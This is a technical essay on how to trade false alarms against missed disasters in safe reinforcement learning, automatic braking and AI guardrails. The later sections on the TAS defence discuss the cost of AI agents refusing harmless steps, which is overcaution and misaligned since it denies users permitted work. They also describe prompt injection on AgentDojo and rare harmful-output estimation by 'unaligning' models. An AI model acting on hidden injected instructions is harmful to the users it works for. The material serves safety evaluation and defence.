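In the running example, the two errors do similar damage per use, but missed catastrophes become much worse as the disaster grows. Comparing the errors requires knowing what the agent gains from an action, which the tail cost does not measure.

### The price of each error

Suppose each use of an action brings a benefit of 0.2, on the same scale as the costs. The risky action costs 0.5 per use on average, so an agent that takes it after missing the possible disaster loses an average of 0.3 per use. An agent that refuses the safe action because of a phantom catastrophe gives up a benefit of 0.2 each time.

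An action that ends in a disaster of cost $D$ with probability $p$, and brings a benefit $b$, is worth taking on average if

$$p < \frac{b}{D}.$$

The right-hand side is the acceptable probability, and the table shows how it changes with the size of the disaster. The last column uses the rule of three to give the number of failure-free trials needed to certify an action at that probability.

| Cost of the disaster | Loss per use, missed one-in-200 disaster | Loss per use, phantom on the safe action | Acceptable probability | Clean trials to certify |
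|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 10,000 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |

Raising the cost of a disaster a hundredfold makes a missed disaster about 250 times as bad as a phantom one, but it also makes almost any action hard to approve. An action with a disaster rate of one in 100,000 is well worth taking even when the disaster costs 10,000, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 150,000 trials without one. A budget on tail cost has much the same effect. At α = 0.05, a budget of 5 allows a disaster that costs 100 once in 400 uses, and one that costs 10,000 once in 40,000 uses.

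Errors near the acceptable probability do little damage. The milder action causes a disaster with a cost of 100 once in 500 uses, so its average cost equals its benefit. Refusing it is a phantom catastrophe under the budget of 5, but the agent loses nothing on average. Borderline phantoms like this are the most common when the records are accurate, so a count of phantoms can overstate the harm.

How long an error lasts also matters. On average, the risky action's first disaster comes on the 200th use, when the agent has gained 40 and lost 100. If it then gives up the action, its net loss from the miss is 60. A phantom on the safe action causes the same loss after 300 lost opportunities, and phantoms tend to persist because the agent stops collecting evidence. With a disaster of 10,000, the phantom would take almost 50,000 lost opportunities to cause as much loss as the miss.

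### Losses outside the average

Some disasters stop the agent from learning or earning anything afterward. If it expects to gain 0.2 at every future step and discounts by 0.9999 per step, its future gains are worth 2,000. If a disaster with a direct loss of 100 also destroys the agent, the total loss is 2,100, and the highest acceptable probability falls from one in 500 to one in 10,500. Repetition also makes a disaster more likely, so an agent that takes a one-in-50,000 risk 50,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one. If nobody can recover from it, the average gain does little to justify the risk.

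Phantom catastrophes do harm that is easy to miss, because each user loses too little for anyone to investigate. If a million users each lose 0.2, the total is 200,000, as much as twenty disasters of 10,000, but it appears in no accident report.

The arithmetic also holds only if refusing is harmless. Suppose the agent can refuse only by taking a detour that brings no benefit and does harm averaging 0.4. A phantom that makes it refuse the safe action then loses 0.6 instead of 0.2. The risky action, with a net loss of 0.3, is now better than the detour, so refusing it does damage even though the agent's estimate is correct. For example, braking hard in front of another car to avoid a collision ahead risks one behind.

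False alarms can also lead operators to switch a system off, so phantom catastrophes can cause missed ones. A detector that catches 90% of hazards prevents only 45% of them if half of the drivers disable it. A detector that catches 80% prevents more if every driver leaves it on. The best level of caution therefore depends partly on how many false alarms people will tolerate.

### Biased estimates or asymmetric decisions

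A smoke detector that goes off when someone burns toast is a nuisance, while one that fails in a fire can kill. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse named the smoke detector principle after this difference, and used it to explain why defences such as anxiety and vomiting so often occur without a real threat. Martie Haselton and David Buss applied related reasoning to judgment in their error management theory. They argue that if one kind of mistake regularly did more harm than the other during our evolution, selection should have favoured minds that tend to make the less harmful one.

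An engineer might conclude that a cost critic should overestimate danger on purpose. With a disaster of 10,000, an agent should refuse an action even if 49,999 out of 50,000 refusals prevent nothing. But it can do this with accurate estimates, by refusing at a very low probability. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general rule: choose the option with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities. For two options, this means refusing when

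$$p > \frac{C_{\text{phantom}}}{C_{\text{phantom}} + C_{\text{miss}}},$$

where $C_{\text{phantom}}$ is the loss from refusing when nothing would have happened and $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the loss from accepting when disaster strikes. In the running example these are 0.2 and 99.8, which gives the acceptable probability of 0.002 again. The estimate stays accurate and the decision rule carries the asymmetry.

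For a single decision with known stakes, both approaches can give the same answer. Elkan also proves how to change the share of harmless examples in a training set so that a classifier makes the best decisions for given costs. If the correct threshold is 0.2%, one would keep one harmless trial in 499 to use a threshold of 50% instead. The balanced data set described earlier, which kept one in 199, would lead to correct decisions at a 50% threshold if the benefit were 0.5 and the disaster cost 100. Elkan nevertheless recommends training on the data as they are and calculating the decision from the resulting probabilities.

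Accurate estimates are better mainly because people reuse them. A small boat and an oil tanker could use the same estimate of the collision risk in a channel with different thresholds, but an estimate inflated to suit the tanker would be wrong for the boat. Safety margins also compound when several people add them. Suppose an action has a disaster rate of one in 1,000, which is acceptable when the disaster has a cost of 100. If the designer of the critic doubles the estimate and the designer of the decision rule doubles it again, the rate looks like one in 250 and the agent refuses the action. The problem is worse for a critic that learns from its own predictions, because a 10% margin added at each of ten steps multiplies the first estimate by 2.6.

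Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson made a similar point about error management theory in 2010. Cautious behaviour doesn't require distorted beliefs, so the case for them depends on some limit that keeps a mind from forming accurate ones.

Cost-sensitive decisions need calibrated probabilities, particularly when the stakes vary from case to case, as Zadrozny and Elkan explain in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*. Probabilities are calibrated when, for example, events given a probability of 1% happen about 1% of the time. *Class Probability Estimation and Cost-Sensitive Classification Decisions* notes that the computed probabilities have in many cases been inaccurate.

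An estimate can be right on average and still not be calibrated. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions with 100 records each, about 986 actions have a clean log, and about six of those are as dangerous as the risky action. The plug-in estimate is zero for all 986, so no threshold above zero would make the agent refuse any of them. A calibrated estimate uses the actual disaster rate among actions with clean logs, which is

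$$\frac{6 \times 0.005}{986} \approx \frac{1}{33{,}000}.$$

If the disaster costs 100, its estimated probability is far below the threshold of one in 500, so the agent should accept all 986 actions. If the disaster costs 10,000, the estimate is above the threshold of one in 50,000, so the agent should refuse them all, although 980 are harmless. The estimate is unbiased, and the agent should refuse only because the stakes are high and it has too little data. About 190 clean trials per action would be enough for it to accept them.

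That is far fewer than 150,000, because the calculation assumes that every action is either harmless or has a one-in-200 disaster rate. If some actions had a rate of one in 20,000, they would lose 0.3 per use, and 190 clean trials would provide almost no information about them.

Accurate estimates with an asymmetric decision rule are better when the data can support calibrated probabilities near the threshold and the designer can change the rule. A deliberately high estimate makes sense when the rule is fixed, for example in a bought component with a built-in alarm level, or when the acceptable probability is too small to estimate and an upper bound must be used instead. Raising an estimate to cancel a known downward error, such as minimisation bias, is different because it aims to make the estimate accurate.

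### Phantom braking

Automatic braking systems in cars can brake for nothing, which resembles a phantom catastrophe, or fail to brake for a real obstacle, which resembles a missed one. The systems in the following cases are hazard detectors, which judge whether something is in the car's way. The official documents do not describe any of them as estimating a tail cost.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, spent four years investigating "phantom braking" in about 695,000 Tesla cars. The investigation covered cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, but not emergency braking, which is a separate system. Typically, a car at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents and no crashes. Drivers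 usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 because it saw little demonstrated hazard (*ODI Resume*, 2026).

By the rule of three, no crashes in 25,900 incidents suggests that fewer than one in about 8,600 leads to a crash. The bound is rough because complaints are not a random sample. It also applies only to cars with a driver ready to correct the error, and cars without one might crash more often.

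NHTSA takes false braking more seriously in emergency systems. The standard in NHTSA (2024) requires new cars to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians, but NHTSA expressed concern that unneeded hard braking could cause rear-end crashes. In one of the standard's two tests for false braking, the car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it drives between two vehicles stopped in the neighbouring lanes. In both tests, the system must add less than 0.25 g to any braking by the driver, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Consumer Reports wanted no extra braking, but NHTSA replied that braking below that limit is hard to measure and unlikely to cause a crash.

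Passing these tests shows little about false braking in ordinary traffic. NHTSA calls them only a baseline, and an industry group objected that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific test.

Carmakers also objected to the requirement that cars avoid all contact in the collision tests. They argued that it would force systems to brake earlier, on weaker evidence, and so cause more false alarms. For pedestrians, the industry proposed allowing contact at up to 25 km/h in tests above 30 km/h, which would give a system more time to confirm that braking was needed. NHTSA refused, saying that hitting a person is unacceptable at any speed and that well-designed systems should not brake falsely. At least one of six 2023 models met all the pedestrian requirements, so the braking is achievable, but this result doesn't show how often the same car would brake for nothing on real roads.

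eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* also bars manufacturers from providing an off switch, with exceptions such as police vehicles and towing. The system must return to its default mode each time the driver starts the car, except after certain off-road settings. These rules keep drivers who are annoyed by false alarms from disabling the system and missing real hazards, but drivers still have to put up with any false alarms that remain.

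NHTSA estimates that its automatic emergency braking standard, FMVSS 127, would save at least 360 lives a year, while an industry leader predicted that it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). In November 2026 the agency proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031 and asked for data on false braking and its dangers (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). A safety group replied that the delay "further imperils the safety of all who use our roadways" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

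### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

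| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The system plans to steer around an unknown object |
| 1.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
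| 0.2 | Suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system starts to plan a gradual slowdown |
| 0 | The car hits her at about 39 mph |

Uber introduced the one-second suppression of braking because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real, and the operator could take over. However, the system did not alert the operator that the second had begun. If the maximum braking it allowed could not prevent a collision after that second, the system did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

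The delay was one of several failures. The system never recognised the woman as a pedestrian, and it discarded the record of her movement each time it reclassified her, so for more than four seconds it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It also limited how fast braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to 30–35 mph under this limit, and to 20–25 mph with the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash.

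The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by a phone and that Uber's poor safety practices contributed. The operator had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The investigators accepted that a brief suppression may be reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are normal, but found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk. Uber had accepted a greater chance of missing a real hazard and relied on the operator to compensate for it.

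Uber's system also disabled the emergency braking fitted by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, because the two radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

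Uber later removed the suppression and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. At higher speeds a car needs more distance to stop, so its system has to decide earlier and on less evidence.

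## Can one error be reduced without increasing the other?

Reducing one error without increasing the other requires information that helps separate safe actions from dangerous ones. Raising every cost estimate makes the agent miss fewer dangers but refuse more harmless actions, and lowering every estimate does the reverse. Many safe reinforcement learning methods mainly raise the estimates. Others collect better evidence, for instance by searching for failures, and can reduce both errors.

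Suppose an agent has one log for the risky action, which has a 1-in-200 chance of disaster, and another for a low-risk action, which has a 1-in-2,000 chance of the same disaster. Their true tail costs at α = 0.05 are 10 and 1, so under a budget of 5 the agent should refuse the first and accept the second. The table shows how often the agent gets each decision wrong when it uses the plug-in estimate. Adding a safety margin of 2 to every estimate has the same effect as lowering the budget from 5 to 3.

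| Trials of each action | Refuse if the estimate is above | Low-risk action refused (phantom) | Risky action accepted (missed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 9% | 4% |
| 4,000 | 5 | under 0.1% | 1% |
| 4,000 | 3 | 0.5% | under 0.1% |

With 1,000 trials, the margin removes two thirds of the misses and makes phantoms about six times as common. That may be a good trade if the disaster is bad enough. With 4,000 trials, both errors are rarer at either threshold than at any threshold in the upper half of the table.

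Knowing more about the circumstances also helps. If the risky action's disasters all happen in fog, and one trip in ten is foggy, the disaster rate is one in 20 in fog and zero otherwise. An agent that can detect fog then has to refuse the action on only one trip in ten, instead of on every trip. Rescaling the estimates adds no such information, which may be why recalibration failed on Prasad's arcade critics.

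### Deliberate overestimates

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to overestimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Its training minimises

$$w\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\hat Q] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\hat Q]\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Q - \text{target})^2\big].$$

The first term, with weight $w$, lowers the estimates for actions in the stored data and raises them for actions that the current policy would take. An action that the policy favours but that is rare in the data therefore gets a higher cost estimate than it would from the data alone. The second term is ordinary training.

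Before each step, the agent draws 100 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate. This probably cancels some of the deliberate overestimate, because the lowest of 100 noisy estimates tends to be too low (minimisation bias).

One proven upper limit on the probability of failure after each policy update is the tolerated probability, plus terms for sampling error and the size of the update, minus Δ/(1−γ). Here Δ is the critic's average overestimate of the risk that the policy's actions add. At γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 0.001 lowers the limit by 0.1. Because a larger overestimate always lowers the limit, this guarantee does not protect against phantom catastrophes.

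On five simulated tasks, such as walking without falling and pushing a block without toppling it, the method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better reward. A stricter limit on failures made the reward rise more slowly, and even a limit of zero allowed quite a few failures early on, before the critic had learned where the dangers were. Bharadhwaj and colleagues did not report how often the critic rejected a harmless action, and a slow rise in reward is only an indirect sign of such rejections.

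Caution does less lasting harm if it decreases as data accumulate. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) trained a small off-road car with several distributional critics and pooled their predictions into one distribution. Pooling raises the estimated tail cost when the critics' predictions differ, so actions with uncertain estimates look worse. The car started with tight limits on its actions, and the method widened them only when the critics predicted with confidence that actions near the limits were safe.

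The car was more than 10% faster than with earlier methods and had fewer than half as many failures during training. The limits ruled out some speeds that were in fact safe, but the car kept collecting data near them, so these phantoms were temporary. The upper bounds that Wu and colleagues computed from several critics shrink similarly. The evidence here is also failures and speed, not a rate of false alarms.

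### Collisions and timeouts

A driving experiment by Li and colleagues shows something close to both errors. Their method, COX-Q, pools the quantiles of several cost critics and can discard the lowest ones before averaging. If the pooled quantiles are 0, 0, 2 and 10, the average is 3, or 6 without the lowest two. On navigation tasks with rare costs, the researchers kept all the quantiles because discarding too many can hinder learning.

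COX-Q caps the cost of its exploration, unlike ORAC, the optimistic method in McCarthy and colleagues' maze. It steps from its usual action towards a more promising one and stops where the predicted average cost reaches the budget. If the budget is 10, the current prediction is 8 and the predicted cost rises by 4 per unit of distance, the step can be at most half a unit long. When the prediction is already over budget, the agent steps only in directions that should lower the cost without lowering the reward.

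In the driving simulator, a car had 60 seconds to get through one of three traffic situations. Li and colleagues tested each trained policy in 2,000 episodes per situation. The ORAC version in the table uses the same kind of critics as COX-Q, so the two differ mainly in how they explore. Wu and colleagues found that the critic in SAC-Lagrangian, the standard method, underestimates costs.

| Situation | Collisions, SAC-Lagrangian | Collisions, ORAC | Collisions, COX-Q | Timeouts, SAC-Lagrangian | Timeouts, ORAC | Timeouts, COX-Q |
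|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 194 | 97 | 99 | 2 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection | 33 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction | 55 | 28 | 21 | 0 | 86 | 5 |

In the overtaking task, ORAC halved the collisions but failed to finish 44% of the episodes. COX-Q had about as many collisions as ORAC, no timeouts, and 31% to 52% as many unsafe events during training.

A car can also time out because it never learned a good manoeuvre, so a timeout does not prove a phantom catastrophe. Each method was trained only once, so one unlucky run could explain much of the gap between them. Under COX-Q, about 5% of the overtaking episodes still ended in a collision, probably because the simulated cars change lanes instantly and without signalling, and better estimates can do little to prevent such collisions.

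The cap on exploration also relies on the cost estimates. Li and colleagues note that it does not work well early in training, when the critics are unreliable.

### Assuming the worst of several theories

An agent can also be cautious about which model of the world is correct. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that assigns probabilities to many world-models and updates them as it learns. The agent selects models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold β, for example 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across those models.

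For any event that has never happened, one of the models matches the true world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever after. The agent's observations before the event fit both models equally well, so this model stays in the set if β is close enough to 1. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst case of zero reward, so the agent either avoids it or asks a mentor, such as a trusted person, to decide.

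The agent therefore treats every unprecedented event as a catastrophe, whether it is a nuclear accident or a cure for a disease. If the zero-reward model starts with probability $w_E$, the agent never causes the event on its own initiative with a probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

With $w_E$ at 1%, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999.

The mentor keeps this agent useful by trying new actions. When no harm follows, the agent learns that the action was safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. It can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an option with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, the agent learns to pick the better option more than half the time.

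These proofs cover only the long run, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments in which a more extreme pessimism, which always assumes the worst possible outcome, did more harm than good.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a related idea for a guardrail that checks each action before the agent takes it. Averaging the risk over all theories can hide a danger if the correct theory is in the minority. They instead find the theory τ that maximises

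$$P(\tau \mid \text{data}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \tau)$$

and use its probability of harm as an upper bound. With enough independent data, this bound is at least as high as the true probability, provided that the correct theory had a nonzero probability at the start.

Suppose a guardrail starts by assigning equal probability to two theories about an action, a disaster rate of one in 200 and a rate of one in 20,000. After 100 clean trials, the average risk is 0.19%, below the 0.25% that the budget of 5 allows, so a guardrail that uses the average accepts the action. The cautious guardrail still uses the higher rate, 0.5%, and refuses.

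The agent switches to the second theory after about 930 clean trials. An action with the higher rate would get through that many trials cleanly only about 1% of the time, so misses are rare, but a low-risk action remains a phantom catastrophe until the switch. If the agent refuses the action in the meantime, someone else has to run the trials.

Bengio and colleagues also compared guardrails on an "exploding bandit", a game with ten options in which a bad choice can kill the agent. They measured deaths and reward. Deaths are missed catastrophes, while lost reward is due to phantom catastrophes as well as other mistakes.

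A guardrail also fails if its predictor systematically underestimates harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor by accident. The predictor would have to make many coordinated mistakes about harm while staying accurate enough to score well, and nothing in its training pushes it towards making them.

### Cautious about one question, careless about another

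A critic that predicts the risky action will always cost 1 overestimates its average cost, which is 0.5, but underestimates its tail cost, which is 10. Whether an assumption is cautious therefore depends on what it is used to estimate. Zhao and colleagues show that this also holds for assumptions about failure rates.

In a simplified version of their argument, an engineer is 90% sure that an action is harmless and has no idea how dangerous it is otherwise. The action then completes 1,000 trials without a disaster. The engineer wants to replace the unknown disaster rate with the most pessimistic one.

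For the chance that the disaster rate exceeds the limit of one in 400, the worst assumption is a rate just above the limit. A lower rate would be within the limit, and a higher one would probably have caused a disaster by now. This assumption gives a chance of 0.9%. For the average disaster rate, the worst assumption is a rate of about one in 1,000, because an action with that rate could easily have caused no disasters in the test. The average is then about one in 25,000.

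Using the first assumption for the second question gives an average of one in 44,000, which is too low. Using the second assumption for the first question makes the engineer certain that the action is within the limit. Both mistakes make the action look safer, and Zhao and colleagues found errors in the same direction in their self-driving car examples.

Engineers can also use prior knowledge, if they can justify it. The rule of three requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a car is as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues' method requires 69 million if engineers are already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, for example because a simple, verified safety system can stop it. If they are only 10% confident, it requires 476 million.

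### Searching for failures

Random testing spends most of its time on harmless trials. If engineers suspect that the risky action's disasters happen in fog, they can run all 1,000 test trips in fog and correct for it afterwards. This method is called importance sampling. If $P(x)$ is how often condition $x$ occurs in reality and $Q(x)$ is how often it occurs in the test, the estimated disaster rate is

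$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,C_i,$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if trial $i$ ended in disaster and 0 otherwise. Fog is ten times as common in the test as in reality, so each trial counts for 0.1. The engineers should see about 50 disasters, and the estimate varies by about 14% around the true rate, compared with 45% for 1,000 random trials.

This test can also clear a harmless action. If no disaster occurs in 1,000 foggy trips, the rule of three gives a tail cost of at most 0.6, well within the budget of 5. After 1,000 random trips without a disaster, the bound is 6, so the engineers still can't approve the action. However, the 0.6 bound is wrong if disasters also happen on ice.

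Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a neural network to find the conditions in which an agent is likely to fail. A finished agent rarely fails, so they trained the network on data from weaker versions of the agent, which failed often during training. In one test, the agent controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it typically fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a long random test could easily have found no falls.

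To find a failure, the method draws many starting positions and runs the one the network predicts is most dangerous. On the humanoid, this took a median of 33 episodes, while random testing took about 3,100 times as many. On a simulated driving task, it took 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing, and the median reduction over five agents was a factor of 198.

To estimate the failure rate, they sample starting positions in proportion to the square root of the predicted risk and then correct with the formula above. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as none is zero. They count an estimate as accurate only if it is within a fixed factor of the truth, whether too high or too low. The method stops being useful if the final agent fails in ways that the weaker versions never did.

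Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, which may give a dangerous answer only once in millions of tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model's internal activity towards unsafe answers, samples 1,000 answers per question and reweights them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the model's weights until the rare output becomes common. This method was tested on two small models with more than 300 events of known probability. For outputs with a probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, including training computation. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

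The main danger is that the altered model produces only the easiest kind of failure. Suppose a harmful output can arise in two ways, each with a probability of one in 100 million, and the altered model produces the first half the time and the second once in 10,000 tries. About 99% of tests with 128 samples will not include the second way, and their estimates will be about half the true risk. The other tests will give estimates about 40 times the true risk. The average estimate is correct, but almost every test underestimates the risk, as with the plug-in tail cost.

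Mixing in some ordinary tests prevents the largest overestimates. If 10% of the trials come from the real distribution, no trial can have a weight above 10. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for language models, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does it to certify that a system rarely fails from a given set of starting states. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses a similar mixture for a robot that fails in 3.6 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, random testing would need about 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100.

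Another protection is to use two methods with different weaknesses. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples from a version of the model that fails more often. In one example, 124 of 1,024 answers were failures. It then extends a straight line from the logarithm of that failure rate back to the original model, and compares the result with an estimate made by reweighting the same answers. The first estimate can be wrong if the true relationship is not a straight line, and the second if the amplified model rarely shows some kind of failure, so a gap between them is a sign that at least one may be wrong.

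Failures are harder to find when they require both an unusual situation and bad luck within it. If the situation occurs one time in 1,000 and the bad luck then occurs one time in 100, only one trial in 100,000 fails on average. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) uses a generative model to search for both together, and shows that the joint search finds more failures only if the score guiding it is higher for failures than for harmless outcomes.

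These methods estimate how often a whole system fails, which helps engineers decide whether to use it, but a cost critic needs estimates for individual actions. Engineers can add the failures they find to the critic's training data, but they have to correct for the overrepresentation of failures, or the critic will predict many phantom catastrophes.

### Both error rates for language-model agents

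Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, report a false-positive and a false-negative rate for a tail-cost budget. Their system, TAS, guards language-model agents that use tools such as email and file access. Before each step, it samples 200 possible outcomes, and rules and a second language model score the cost of each. TAS computes a weighted average of the highest 5% of costs and rejects the step if the average exceeds what remains of the budget for the whole task. After three failed retries, it stops the task with a safe reply.

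TAS was compared with five earlier defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. The agents ran on GPT-4o.

| Defence | "False positives" | "False negatives" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 47.5% |
| Progent | 37.3% | 46.5% |
| Firewalls | 47.2% | 12.7% |
| DRIFT | 69.4% | 15.8% |
| GuardAgent | 65.1% | 5.0% |
| Sentinel | 89.8% | 5.0% |
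| TAS | 36.7% | 3.9% |

TAS is best in both columns, but the first column counts every unfinished task, not just those stopped by false alarms. It equals 100% minus the share of tasks the agent completed. An agent with no defence refuses nothing and still scores 43.3%. The second column is the share of attacks that succeeded.

In the table, TAS still stopped most attacks without substantially reducing task completion. With the stronger GPT-5.2, adding TAS lowered the rate of successful attacks from 6.8% to 1.4% and task completion from 76.9% to 76.4%.

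Changing the budget trades one error for the other. Pan and colleagues found that a smaller budget blocked more dangerous steps but also rejected more harmless ones, and a larger budget did the reverse. Taking more samples worked better. On another benchmark, with malicious instructions in the user's request, an average of 75% of attacks succeeded across four models when TAS sampled one outcome per step, and 45% when it sampled 200. Without attacks, the agents completed 63% of tasks with one sample and 64% with 200. Some of this gain still comes from raising the estimates, which has the same effect as a smaller budget, because the worst 5% of a single sample is just that sample, which usually underestimates the tail. The extra samples and scoring raise the computation to 2.3 times that of an undefended agent.

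Task completion is also a crude measure of refusals. When Pan and colleagues replaced the tail measure with an ordinary average, the agents completed 59% of tasks instead of 64%. An average is never higher than the tail cost, so using it under the same budget should not cause more steps to be rejected. Something other than refusals therefore probably affects task completion.

Changing 10% of the cost scores at random raised the share of successful attacks by only half a percentage point, but reduced task completion from 63.6% to 59.4%. This fits the earlier argument that noise in estimated costs raises tail estimates and so produces more phantom catastrophes than missed ones.
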